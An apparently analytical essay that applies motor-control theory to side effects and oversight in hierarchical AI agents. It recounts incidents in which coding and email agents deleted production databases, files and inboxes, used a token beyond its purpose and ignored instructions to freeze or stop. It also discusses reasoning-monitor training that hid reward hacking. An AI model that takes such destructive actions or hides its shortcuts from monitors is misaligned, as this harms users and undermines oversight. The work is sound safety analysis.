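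The researchers restored the full description of the constraint in 64 handoffs. The share of runs in which the next agent recognised the constraint rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, adding only an explicit instruction to stop also reduced forbidden actions to zero, whereas adding only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. The agent needed to know that the problem ruled out the action, not just that the problem existed.

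These percentages don't estimate how often real handoffs fail. The tasks were artificial, Sun and colleagues chose kinds of handoff likely to weaken a constraint, and the next agent was told not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports a lower figure from a more natural setting, in which a lead agent worked with sub-agents to build AI tools, such as one that reviews contracts. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), something went wrong because the lead agent didn't pass on a detail it had. In one, the sub-agent never learned the name of the field that held the contract, so the finished tool couldn't read it.

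That kind of loss is easy to notice because the software performs badly. On the compliance tasks, builds with a lost detail scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes another loss that affects the task itself, in which a sub-agent failed to open a web page and didn't report the failure, so the lead agent kept asking for the same page. A missing detail that matters only to a bystander would leave the score unchanged.

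Delegation doesn't always lose information. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) had agents consult a store of files, one of them forged. When the lead agent and the sub-agent were the same strong model, they made no more errors than that model working alone. A weaker sub-agent mentioned that the file's origin was missing, which was the warning sign, in only 96 of 180 reports. The study therefore attributes the lost information to the weak sub-agent rather than to delegation. However, the warning sign affected whether the final answer was right, so a capable sub-agent had a reason to report it. The result is little evidence of whether the same sub-agent would report a change that didn't affect the answer.

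### Learned defaults

Language-model agents keep many task-irrelevant variables at sensible values without being told to, because training on human writing, and then on examples and feedback, has taught them what people usually want. These learned defaults resemble the resting posture that engineers add to a robot arm.

Defaults learned in training are a serious objection to applying the theory from the written instructions alone. Yang and colleagues found that models already met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts when the prompt left them out. They think that further training has built in the requirements that apply most widely. Most runs in the *Overeager Coding Agents* benchmark contained no unauthorised action, although many such actions were possible. If training has taught the agent to pursue a default, the variable is relevant to the agent even when the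 instructions omit it, and the theory no longer predicts that it will drift.

Defaults protect common cases better than unusual ones. Deleting a file that looks like an old backup is harmless in most folders, but a model that has learned this will make a serious mistake in a folder where that file holds the only copy of the passwords. The low score on conditional requirements is consistent with this. Defaults can also come from bad human habits. Every task in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark reproduces a human security mistake, and models have learned from much code that contains such mistakes.

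A default that keeps an agent from causing unwanted changes may also fail to make it correct changes that have other causes. An agent that has learned not to touch other people's files will rarely damage them on purpose, but the same habit could stop it from repairing a file that something else has damaged. A count of unauthorised actions would not include this failure to repair, so the agent would look entirely safe.

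### A direct test

None of these experiments disturbs an unspecified variable mid-task to see whether the agent restores it. Hägele and colleagues repeat their tasks but score the specified result, and the benchmarks for unrequested changes score what the agent does to otherwise stable surroundings. The experiments on human movement suggest how to combine these two approaches.

The task should have a specified and an unspecified variable in the same units, so that their spreads are comparable. For example, an agent could be told to set up a server on which two services use a total of 8 gigabytes of memory, without being told how to split it. The split starts at 4 gigabytes each, and the services' owners would like to keep it equal. This is the earlier problem of two variables with a fixed sum.

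First, the researcher would run the task about 100 times from identical copies of the server and compare the spread of the total with the spread of the difference. If the difference had a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte, its average over 100 runs would be accurate to about 0.1 gigabytes, which is enough to detect a modest bias. The agent might well choose 4 and 4 every time. That would show a strong default, but not what the agent does after something upsets the balance.

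In other runs, a tool that the agent uses would change the settings midway. In half of these runs, the tool would move 1 gigabyte from one service to the other, leaving the total at 8, and in the other half it would add 1 gigabyte to one service, making the total 9. The change should come from the agent's own tool, because an agent that found an unexplained change might reasonably assume that a colleague had made it on purpose. The researcher would also need to record whether the agent checked the settings afterwards, since it can't correct a change it hasn't detected.

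In a third set of runs, an unequal split would be useful. For example, the agent could finish sooner if one service had more memory. In a fourth set, each run would start from where the previous one ended, so any drift could accumulate.

| Measurement | If the agent corrects only what the task needs | If it exploits the split | If a default protects the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte added to the total | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
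| 1 gigabyte moved between services | Leaves it | Leaves it, or moves more if that helps | Moves it back |
| Unequal split made useful | Shifts the average only as a by-product | Shifts the average towards the useful split | Changes little |
| Runs linked in a chain | Difference wanders | Difference moves steadily one way | Difference stays near zero |

The same test could examine the effect of a hierarchy. A lead agent would delegate the settings to a sub-agent running the same model, to rule out a weaker sub-agent as the explanation. The sub-agent would report only the total in some runs and the memory of each service in others. If the lead agent asked for the split to be restored only when the report showed it, the neglect would come from leaving the split out of the report. If it ignored the split in both cases, a fuller report would not be enough, and the lead agent would also need a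 reason to restore the split.

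## Incidents with deployed agents

Deployed agents have access to databases, notes and email that their instructions barely mention, and some have destroyed such data during routine jobs. Nobody reran these jobs to see whether the loss would recur, so the incidents can't replace the memory test proposed above. But several users and companies have described what they asked for, what the agent did and what they lost. Their accounts give some idea of whether the lost data was really unspecified, whether losing it helped the task, and which part of the system had the information to prevent the loss.

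### A simpler way to delete duplicates

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes losing the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a record called the state file. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

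Grigorev had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to build it again. He noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the agent. He asked the agent to separate the new resources from those in the live system. He intended it to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev copied his old Terraform files to the new computer and pointed the agent to them for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then reported that it couldn't finish the job as before and would use Terraform's "destroy" command, which it called "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent proceed.

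The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, while Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and automatically tests each night that they can be restored.

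The state file is a summary state that Terraform uses to determine what to delete. Losing the course platform did not help remove the duplicates. It was a by-product of choosing the simpler method, much as the imbalance between the two tanks was a by-product of pumping with less effort. But the tanks become unequal even when the controller has correct information, while the same Terraform command would probably have been harmless with the right state file.

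Grigorev had a chance to stop both mistakes. He caught the agent creating unwanted resources because he saw a list of them. But before the deletion, he saw only the agent's sensible reason for choosing a method.

### A repair that deleted live data

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is separate from the live system. The agent found that some login credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

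The agent needed an access token and found one in an unrelated file, where PocketOS had stored it for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and with a single request the agent deleted the volume holding the live data in nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

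Railway later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces the same delay for the API and gives this incident as the reason. Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower access existed, but accepts that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

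Crane also says the agent broke its safety rules, and the agent agreed when he asked it to explain itself. But the rule it quoted against destructive actions covers commands in git, a program that stores versions of code, and doesn't mention storage volumes. The lost data therefore falls somewhere between a protected variable and an unspecified one. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it deleted the volume as a means to an end, and losing the live data was a mistake that didn't help with its task. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action.

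Crane couldn't intervene, because the agent didn't ask him and nine seconds was too short for him to notice. The agent could have checked which environment used the volume. Railway's API received the volume's exact identifier, and Crane argues that the API should have named the service using the volume and asked for confirmation. As the level closest to the details, the API was well placed to give a warning, but its designers hadn't built one in.

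An AWS outage in December 2025 may be a clearer example of a directed side effect, but the parties dispute what happened. GeekWire summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. In that account, Kiro rebuilt the environment as a repair, and the outage was a side effect. Amazon told CRN that the cause was user error in setting access controls, "not AI" (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Access controls can explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it would choose to. AWS has since added mandatory reviews and training, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*.

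### Agents that broke explicit instructions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform with its own coding agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes nine days of work on a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that it had erased the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had also told it not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025).

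Replit recovered the data. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among Replit's fixes. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the deletion helped with anything Lemkin had asked for, and the agent shouldn't have been changing the code during a freeze.

Once an explicit rule is part of an agent's objective, the variable the rule protects is task-relevant, and an optimal controller would protect it. Minimal intervention therefore doesn't explain why an agent would break the rule. The accounts of the Replit case don't establish what went wrong, but two later incidents suggest possible causes.

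Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary. She says the instruction was lost in the process.

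The agent began deleting email, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails, so it is unclear how much was lost. None of these accounts mentions a change to OpenClaw afterwards.

If Yue's explanation is right, the agent's instructions initially required her approval, but that requirement became unspecified halfway through the job. This resembles the handoffs in which agents passed on the facts without the restrictions. It would also explain why weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem, since the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. But the AI Incident Database also reports that the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. Those commands came after the deletions had begun, so the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why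 they failed.

The other incident seems to have involved a mistake about which files the rule covered. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on the same report, says the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the working files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was meant to delete. The evidence is weaker than in the other cases because it rests on a Reddit post that is no longer available.

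Deleting the originals didn't help complete the task. The file system recorded that the folders were links, but the agent didn't recognise this. This looks like a failure of sensing rather than indifference to the originals.

### Which cases fit the motor control account

The best candidate is an incident on 4 November 2026 involving William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes were gone. He recovered them from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude blaming its own carelessness, but neither the exact model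 nor the cause is public. Neither report mentions a change by Anthropic.

As far as the reports show, Baude's request didn't mention the syllabus, and deleting it wouldn't have helped with the renumbering. The syllabus was therefore unspecified and apparently irrelevant to the task. In the other cases, an instruction at least partly covered the lost data, or deleting the data was a way of doing the task.

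| Incident | Did an instruction protect what was lost? | Did the deletion help the task? | Where was a warning available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, at least by implication | No, but it followed from a simpler method | In the list of resources to delete |
| PocketOS | Partly | The agent intended it as a repair | At Railway, which had the volume's identifier |
| Replit | Yes | No sign that it did | Unclear |
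| Yue's inbox | Yes, until compaction | Yes, if tidying the inbox was the goal | In the original instruction |
| Linked folders | Yes | No | In the file system |
| Baude's notes | Apparently not | No sign that it did | Unclear |

Even Baude's case is incomplete evidence for minimal intervention. The principle predicts only that the agent would not restore a missing syllabus, but here the agent caused the loss itself. The reports don't establish whether Claude noticed the loss before Baude did or could have reversed it.

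An agent's behaviour after the damage is therefore more informative than the damage itself, but most reports include little about it. Abdelwahab claims that agents that make a mistake tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. Once the deletion was over, the agent that followed the linked folders did the opposite and told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. An agent indifferent to the files would have had no reason to report their loss, although the developer's instruction had made them part of the task. The agent in this incident probably couldn't have restored the files, because it had also destroyed the versions saved in git.

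### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells data security, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Even if that list were complete, the failure rate could be one in a thousand or one in ten million, depending on whether agents had done 188,000 runs or 1.88 billion. Controlled tests can estimate a rate because the researchers know how many runs they started.

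The developer with the linked folders reported that he had given the agent 11 similar tasks and that the first ten went well. This doesn't imply a failure rate of one in 11, because he wrote his post only after the failure. Other developers may have completed hundreds of such tasks without a failure, and so had no reason to post.

Dramatic losses are also more likely to become public. A story about a company losing its database in nine seconds spreads quickly, but few people would write about an agent that renamed some old folders. Public reports therefore probably make agents' side effects look more sudden and destructive than they usually are. Losses that someone notices straight away are also more likely to be reported. Grigorev discovered his because the course platform stopped working. If an agent had deleted only an archive that nobody opened, the owner might not have found out for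 years.

Slow drift is the hardest change to find this way because nothing suddenly breaks. Suppose agents maintain a large codebase, and each job has a 2% chance of making any given comment slightly less accurate. No test depends on the comments, so nothing corrects them. After 50 jobs, about 64% of the comments would have become less accurate, though no single job would have looked like an incident. All the losses described here were sudden, so they don't show how often slow drift happens.

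A project's own history would be better evidence. Software projects usually keep every earlier version of their code, so a researcher could take one version from each month and check what share of the comments still matched the code. Comparing several projects would help separate drift from a consistent tendency, such as agents repeatedly removing the same kind of warning.

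## Where to place oversight

People can check a hierarchical agent at four points: the goal they give the upper level, the messages between levels, the lower level's actions, and the state of the world afterwards. The point they choose determines which side effects they can find. A side effect such as comments in a codebase becoming less accurate can go unnoticed over 50 jobs, because the jobs give nobody a reason to read the comments.

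### Four places to check

For the agent that has to make a program run faster on a shared server, a checker can review the goal in seconds and change it before anything has happened. But the goal doesn't mention the photo archive, so it is the same whether or not the archive later survives. The checker can notice the omission only by thinking of the archive unprompted.

Messages between levels can contain more information in language-model agents than in the two-level arm controller. The controller's downward command specifies only how the summary should change, so it contains no information about the null space. But a lead agent might tell a sub-agent to shut down the colleague's database to free memory, and a checker who read this could step in. A checker could also compare each message with the user's original request, which would catch some of the weakened or dropped constraints seen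 in the handoff experiments.

Reading the lower level's actions takes longer, because one message can lead to hundreds of commands. It reveals deletions and shutdowns that don't appear in any message, but a command's effect can depend on information outside the command, such as the state file in the Terraform incident. Harm can also build up from actions that are each sensible. The agent that adds 0.8 litres to one leaking tank and 0.2 to the other makes no obvious mistake at any step. If another program damages the archive and the agent doesn't repair it, there is no action to review.

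Checking the world afterwards can reveal all of these changes if someone recorded how things were before, but by then the harm has already happened.

| Where people check | Archive damaged by another program and left that way | Database shut down to free memory | Tanks 60 litres apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Messages | Only if a report mentions it | If an order or a report mentions it | Not visible if reports give only the total |
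| Actions | Not visible | Visible | Only by tracking what each tank gains and loses |
| World afterwards | Visible | Visible | Visible |

### Why careful reading of a summary is not enough

Suppose the checker reads only the summary state, y = h(x), which for the tanks is the total amount of water. Each tank holds 50 litres in state x, while one holds 80 and the other 20 in state x′. Since h(x) = h(x′) = 100, the checker has no basis for judging the two states differently.

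Guessing doesn't help. If the checker raises an alarm at random in 10% of cases where the total is 100, it will catch 10% of the unequal tanks and wrongly flag 10% of the equal ones. The same argument applies to any two states that differ only in the null space. It also applies to any checker, including a committee or a more capable AI model, because the argument depends only on the information the checker receives.

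A series of summaries can reveal more than a single summary if the hidden variable eventually affects the total. If the first tank holds at most 85 litres, for example, it will eventually overflow and the total will fall unexpectedly. But by then the imbalance has begun to interfere with the task, so the agent has its own reason to deal with it. An imbalance that matters only to the tanks' owners never affects the total, so a series of summaries reveals no more about it than a single one.

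The checker could instead ask the sub-agent how much water is in each tank. That works because the answer adds information missing from the summary, but only a checker that had already thought of the difference would ask.

### Adding the variable to the summary

Adding the variable to the summary gives the missing information to the upper level and to anyone checking it, but it also gives the upper level a larger problem to solve. Todorov and colleagues designed their hierarchy to avoid the "curse of dimensionality", in which the work of finding an optimal controller grows rapidly with the number of variables. If a designer divides each variable into ten intervals, the six numbers that Liu and Todorov's upper level receives have a million combinations. Adding the elbow's angle makes it ten million, and the full 28 numbers have 10²⁸.

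With language-model agents, the drawback is longer reports, which take people more time to read and give the lead agent more to keep track of. Yang and colleagues also found that models follow stated requirements less reliably as the number of requirements grows.

The upper level can protect a variable it observes only if its objective rewards correcting that variable and one of its commands can change it. If the objective depends only on the total, an upper level that receives both tank levels will still let them drift apart.

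### Pulling the difference back

A null-space preference, g(x), makes the correction at the lower level without interfering with the upper level's commands. The earlier example of two variables with a fixed sum shows how simple such a preference can be.

Without any pull, the variance of the difference reaches 200 after 100 steps. Now suppose the lower level removes 10% of the difference at every step. If x₁ is 4 higher than x₂, it lowers x₁ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2, and the sum stays the same. Noise still adds 2 to the variance at each step, but the pull multiplies the existing variance by 0.9², or 0.81. The variance settles where these balance, at

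2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5,

which is a spread of about 3.2 instead of 14. The share of runs in which the difference is more than 10 falls from 48% at step 100 to about 0.2%.

At each step, the extra effort for each of the two variables is the square of 5% of the difference. The total averages 2 × 0.05² × 10.5 ≈ 0.05. Controlling the sum already takes an effort of 1, so the protection adds about 5%.

In the version where the tanks leak and one takes more effort to fill, a 10% pull raises the agent's total effort by about 26%. The pull limits the difference between the tanks in the same way as the pipe described earlier, so the average difference settles near 6 litres instead of reaching 60. From then on, the agent has to put an average of 0.5 litres into each tank to replace what leaked, even though pumping into the second takes four times as much effort.

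| Share of the difference removed per step | Typical spread, no load | Extra effort, no load | Average difference under load | Extra effort under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 after 100 steps | 0% | 60 after 100 steps | 0% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5% | 6 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 33% | 1.2 | 66% |

A weak pull can therefore contain drift with little effort, but a steady push still causes a lasting offset. To reduce that offset, designers would have to strengthen the pull or remove the reason for the push.

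All of this depends on someone having specified which difference to control. A preference for equal amounts of water does not control its temperature, so if the owners cared only about temperature, the extra pumping would be wasted.

### Limits, permissions and questions

Hard limits rule out certain actions or states. Todorov and colleagues' scheme allows limits on the controls, because muscles can pull but not push. With these limits, the lower level can no longer compute its commands with a simple formula and has to solve a numerical problem at every step. The upper level may also give a command that the lower level can't carry out within the limits.

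When a command conflicts with the limits, a controller can weigh the command, the limits and the effort against one another and find a compromise. This is reasonable for an arm, where slightly exceeding a limit may be better than not moving. It would be a poor way to protect someone's only copy of a file, because an important enough command could override the limit. A permission that the operating system or cloud provider enforces doesn't have this weakness, and it works even if the agent has misunderstood what it is deleting.

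OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a plan for setting such limits. The agent and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can enforce, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and the time by which the agent must stop. Every scope has such a time limit, and sub-agents must work under the same scope as the agent that delegated to them.

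Narrow permissions obstruct legitimate work. An agent without permission to change a database can't repair it either, so a limit that prevents directed side effects may leave drift uncorrected. Permissions are also coarse. They can stop an agent from editing a file, but when the agent needs to edit it, they can't easily ensure that the comments stay accurate.

The agent can also ask before it acts. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted and unused newsletters cancelled. It recommends that the agent show the user the list of newsletters before cancelling any, and archive the emails rather than delete them. Asking takes the user's time, and OpenAI warns that too many trivial questions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

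What an agent includes in a request for approval can matter more than whether it asks. The request is a summary, so like a report, it can leave out details the user needs. Grigorev approved the deletion of his course platform after reading the agent's reason for it, without a list of what would be deleted.

### Comparing the world before and after

Comparing the current state with an earlier record is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require someone to name the variable in advance. If a program lists every file that changed during the job, the list will include the missing archive even if nobody had thought about it.

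People still have to decide which changes matter. An agent that installs a new version of a library might change thousands of files correctly and one incorrectly. The record is also a summary, and it omits whatever nobody stored. For example, a snapshot of a disk doesn't include an email the agent sent.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose an inspector compares the two variables every 25 steps and resets the difference to zero. Just before an inspection, the difference exceeds 10 in about 16% of cases with drift alone and about 73% under the load. Inspecting every 10 steps reduces these figures to about 3% and 22%. Occasional checks therefore work much better against drift than against a steady load.

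Resetting also has to be possible. OpenAI's 2025 guidance is to back up the current state before any irreversible step, record what the agent did and how to reverse it, and complete a successful dry run first. With a dry run, part of the comparison happens before the action, which would have helped Grigorev more than an accurate list of losses afterward.

### Finding variables that nobody has named

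Most of these remedies need a list of what people care about. One way to get it is to apply the minimal intervention principle in reverse. If people correct relevant variables and let irrelevant ones vary, a variable that stays nearly constant across many demonstrations is probably one they care about.

The roboticist Sylvain Calinon and his colleagues have built minimal-intervention controllers on this idea. The robot learns an average movement from human demonstrations and how much the demonstrations varied around it, then corrects deviations more strongly where the demonstrations varied less. A simple version weights each variable by 1 divided by its variance.

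Suppose several people carry a full cup across a room, and the cup's height varies by 10 centimetres and its tilt by 2 degrees. A robot learns from them, and its penalty for each error is the error divided by that variation, squared. Holding the cup 5 centimetres too high gives a penalty of (5/10)² = 0.25, and tilting it 5 degrees too far gives (5/2)² = 6.25. The robot will therefore keep the cup nearly level but let its height vary, even without an instruction to avoid spilling the water.

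The movement experiments give several reasons to doubt that a variable matters to the task just because it varies little. People aimed near the middle of an arc when any part of it would do, and walkers kept to a narrow range of stride lengths, probably to save energy. A robot making this inference would mistake both for requirements. A variable may also stay constant because nothing disturbed it during the demonstrations. If every demonstration took place in one room, the wall colour would have zero variance and therefore infinite weight.

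Small samples make this worse. With five demonstrations and normally distributed variation, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. The method can also miss something important if the demonstrators never came close to harming it. For example, their paths might vary widely on the far side of the room from a vase, and the data would not show that they would have avoided the vase.

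For software agents, the equivalent data would be records of people doing similar jobs. If developers who fill in a function almost never change its docstring, an agent could learn to leave docstrings alone. The records would have to come from people, because low variation between an agent's own runs shows only what the agent keeps constant. For example, GPT-5 could rewrite every docstring the same way even if nobody wanted it to.

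In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and colleagues (2019) infer what people want from the state of their environment, which is available even when nobody has recorded demonstrations. People have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, so the environment's state reflects their preferences. According to the paper, this evidence is particularly useful for learning which side effects people care about.

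*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot can infer that it should avoid it too. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, accounts for the histories that could have led to the present state and favours preferences that would have made people likely to produce it.

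The more crossings people have made, the more strongly an untrodden carpet suggests that they mind walking on it. Suppose people who don't mind would use the carpet for half of their crossings, people who do mind would never use it, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. An untrodden carpet raises the probability that people mind to 67% after one crossing and 97% after five. But if someone laid the carpet that morning, the robot has counted crossings that never took place and will be far too confident that people mind.

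The same reasoning can identify the unnamed variable in the tank example. Suppose a new agent finds the tanks within 1 litre of each other after 100 steps. If the previous operator had ignored the difference, this would happen by chance in about 6% of runs without the load, and in about one in 15,000 runs with the load and the method of pumping that takes the least effort. Because an equal split would have disappeared without maintenance, finding one is good evidence that someone wanted it.

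Many important things need no maintenance, however. The .env.old file in the *Overeager Coding Agents* benchmark held a live system's only passwords, but it sat untouched among junk files. People also neglect things, so an environment contains both what they wanted and what they never attended to, and an old file could be either.

### Judgement where instructions run out

Developers can also try to train a model to recognise what people would want, without anyone listing it for each task. OpenAI revised its Model Spec with this aim on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to use good judgement in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

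The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes considering the people it affects and following professional norms. A model that had fully learned these values would treat the colleague's database as part of its task, even if the user had asked only for a faster program. Training would have made many variables task-relevant that the user never specified.

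Relying on judgement makes an agent harder to predict. OpenAI included specific defaults in the 2025 version of its Model Spec because it argued that deriving every answer from broad principles is impractical and makes a model's behaviour less predictable. The model may also go too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI says the model should instead point out overlooked consequences and let the person choose.

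Mowshowitz also notes a change to the rule that tells the model to limit and report side effects. It was a root-level rule, which no user could override, and is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly set aside. He regrets the change, although he mentions an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. It could matter when the side effect harms someone else. For example, a user might waive the rule to get a faster program, leaving a colleague whose database is at risk to rely on the Spec's other principles about harm and care.

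How well any of this works is an empirical question. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A model can apply even excellent judgement only to what it knows about. If the sub-agent's report leaves out the archive, the lead agent can't take it into account, so the sub-agent needs the same judgement. The proposed memory test could measure one part of this by recording whether an agent restores the equal split after its own tool has upset it.

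### Correcting only what is visible

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can check that too. *CoT Monitoring* reports that reading this reasoning can be far more effective at detecting shortcuts in coding tasks than watching only actions and outputs. Penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut might therefore seem sensible.

Google has estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing training run. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

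| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from about 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11. Someone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement even though the number of shortcuts had risen.

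This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the fall.

Training on the model's reasoning corrected a summary of its behaviour, so the behaviour could get worse while the summary improved. Motor control theory predicts that variables outside the summary will go uncorrected. Here those variables also moved in a consistent direction, which is closer to a directed side effect than to drift. This probably happened because training still rewarded successful shortcuts but discouraged the model from mentioning them.

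A similar problem could arise with reports between agents. If developers trained sub-agents to produce reports that reviewers liked, the reports might improve even if the files they described did not. To detect this, the developers would need to check some of the files directly and keep those results separate from the score for the reports.

### How far control theory can help

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues for applying control theory to AI alignment much more widely. He thinks alignment research relies too heavily on observations of particular models, which makes its results hard to generalise, and lacks a clear account of how safeguards at different levels affect one another. He recommends formal optimal control theory for the first problem and an "Alignment Control Stack" for the second.

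The stack has ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom, through training and the model's behaviour, to the governance of society at the top. Each layer has its own controller, which guarantees certain results and passes a few "interface variables" to the layer above. The layer above can treat everything below as a system with known behaviour. The stack resembles Todorov and colleagues' hierarchy, and its interface variables have the same role as y = h(x).

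Perrier illustrates two of the layers with a small model. The training layer adjusts a list of n weights, w, and the behaviour layer produces a single score, such as a measure of toxicity:

y = cᵀw + noise.

Perrier assumes that c, the list of how much each weight contributes to the score, is known. With two weights and c = (1, 1), the score is the sum of the weights plus noise, so this is the familiar example of two variables with a fixed sum. With a billion weights, 999,999,999 independent directions don't affect the score. Perrier's training controller holds the score steady and also penalizes the weights' distance from a target, w*. That can prevent drift in those directions, but only if someone already knows which weights would be good.

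The strongest argument for this approach is that it makes designers write down what each layer measures and passes on, so they can work out the null space before the system runs. Perrier also favours stochastic control, which can bound the probability of failure when an absolute guarantee is impossible. The 10% pull is a small example, since it limits how often the difference goes beyond 10 without guaranteeing that it never will.

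The main objection is that control theory needs a list of variables and a cost for each state, and people disagree about both when it comes to human values. Perrier partly accepts this. He writes that control in the upper layers has to work with economic incentives and social choice, the study of how groups combine conflicting preferences. He also argues that control theory is useful where a layer is hard to formalise, because it can estimate how uncertain the control is. However, that estimate covers only the variables included in the model.

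The objection is less serious for a server than for a society. An engineer can list a server's files, permissions and memory settings almost completely, so the state space can be described even though nobody has decided how much each file matters. There is no comparable list for trust between colleagues or the quality of public debate.

Even a complete list wouldn't settle disagreements about cost. One owner of the tanks might want equal amounts of water, while the other, who pays for the pumping, prefers the cheaper split. They can use the formulas to calculate that keeping the average difference near 6 litres takes 26% more effort, but they would still have to agree on whether that is worth the extra effort before anyone could choose g(x).
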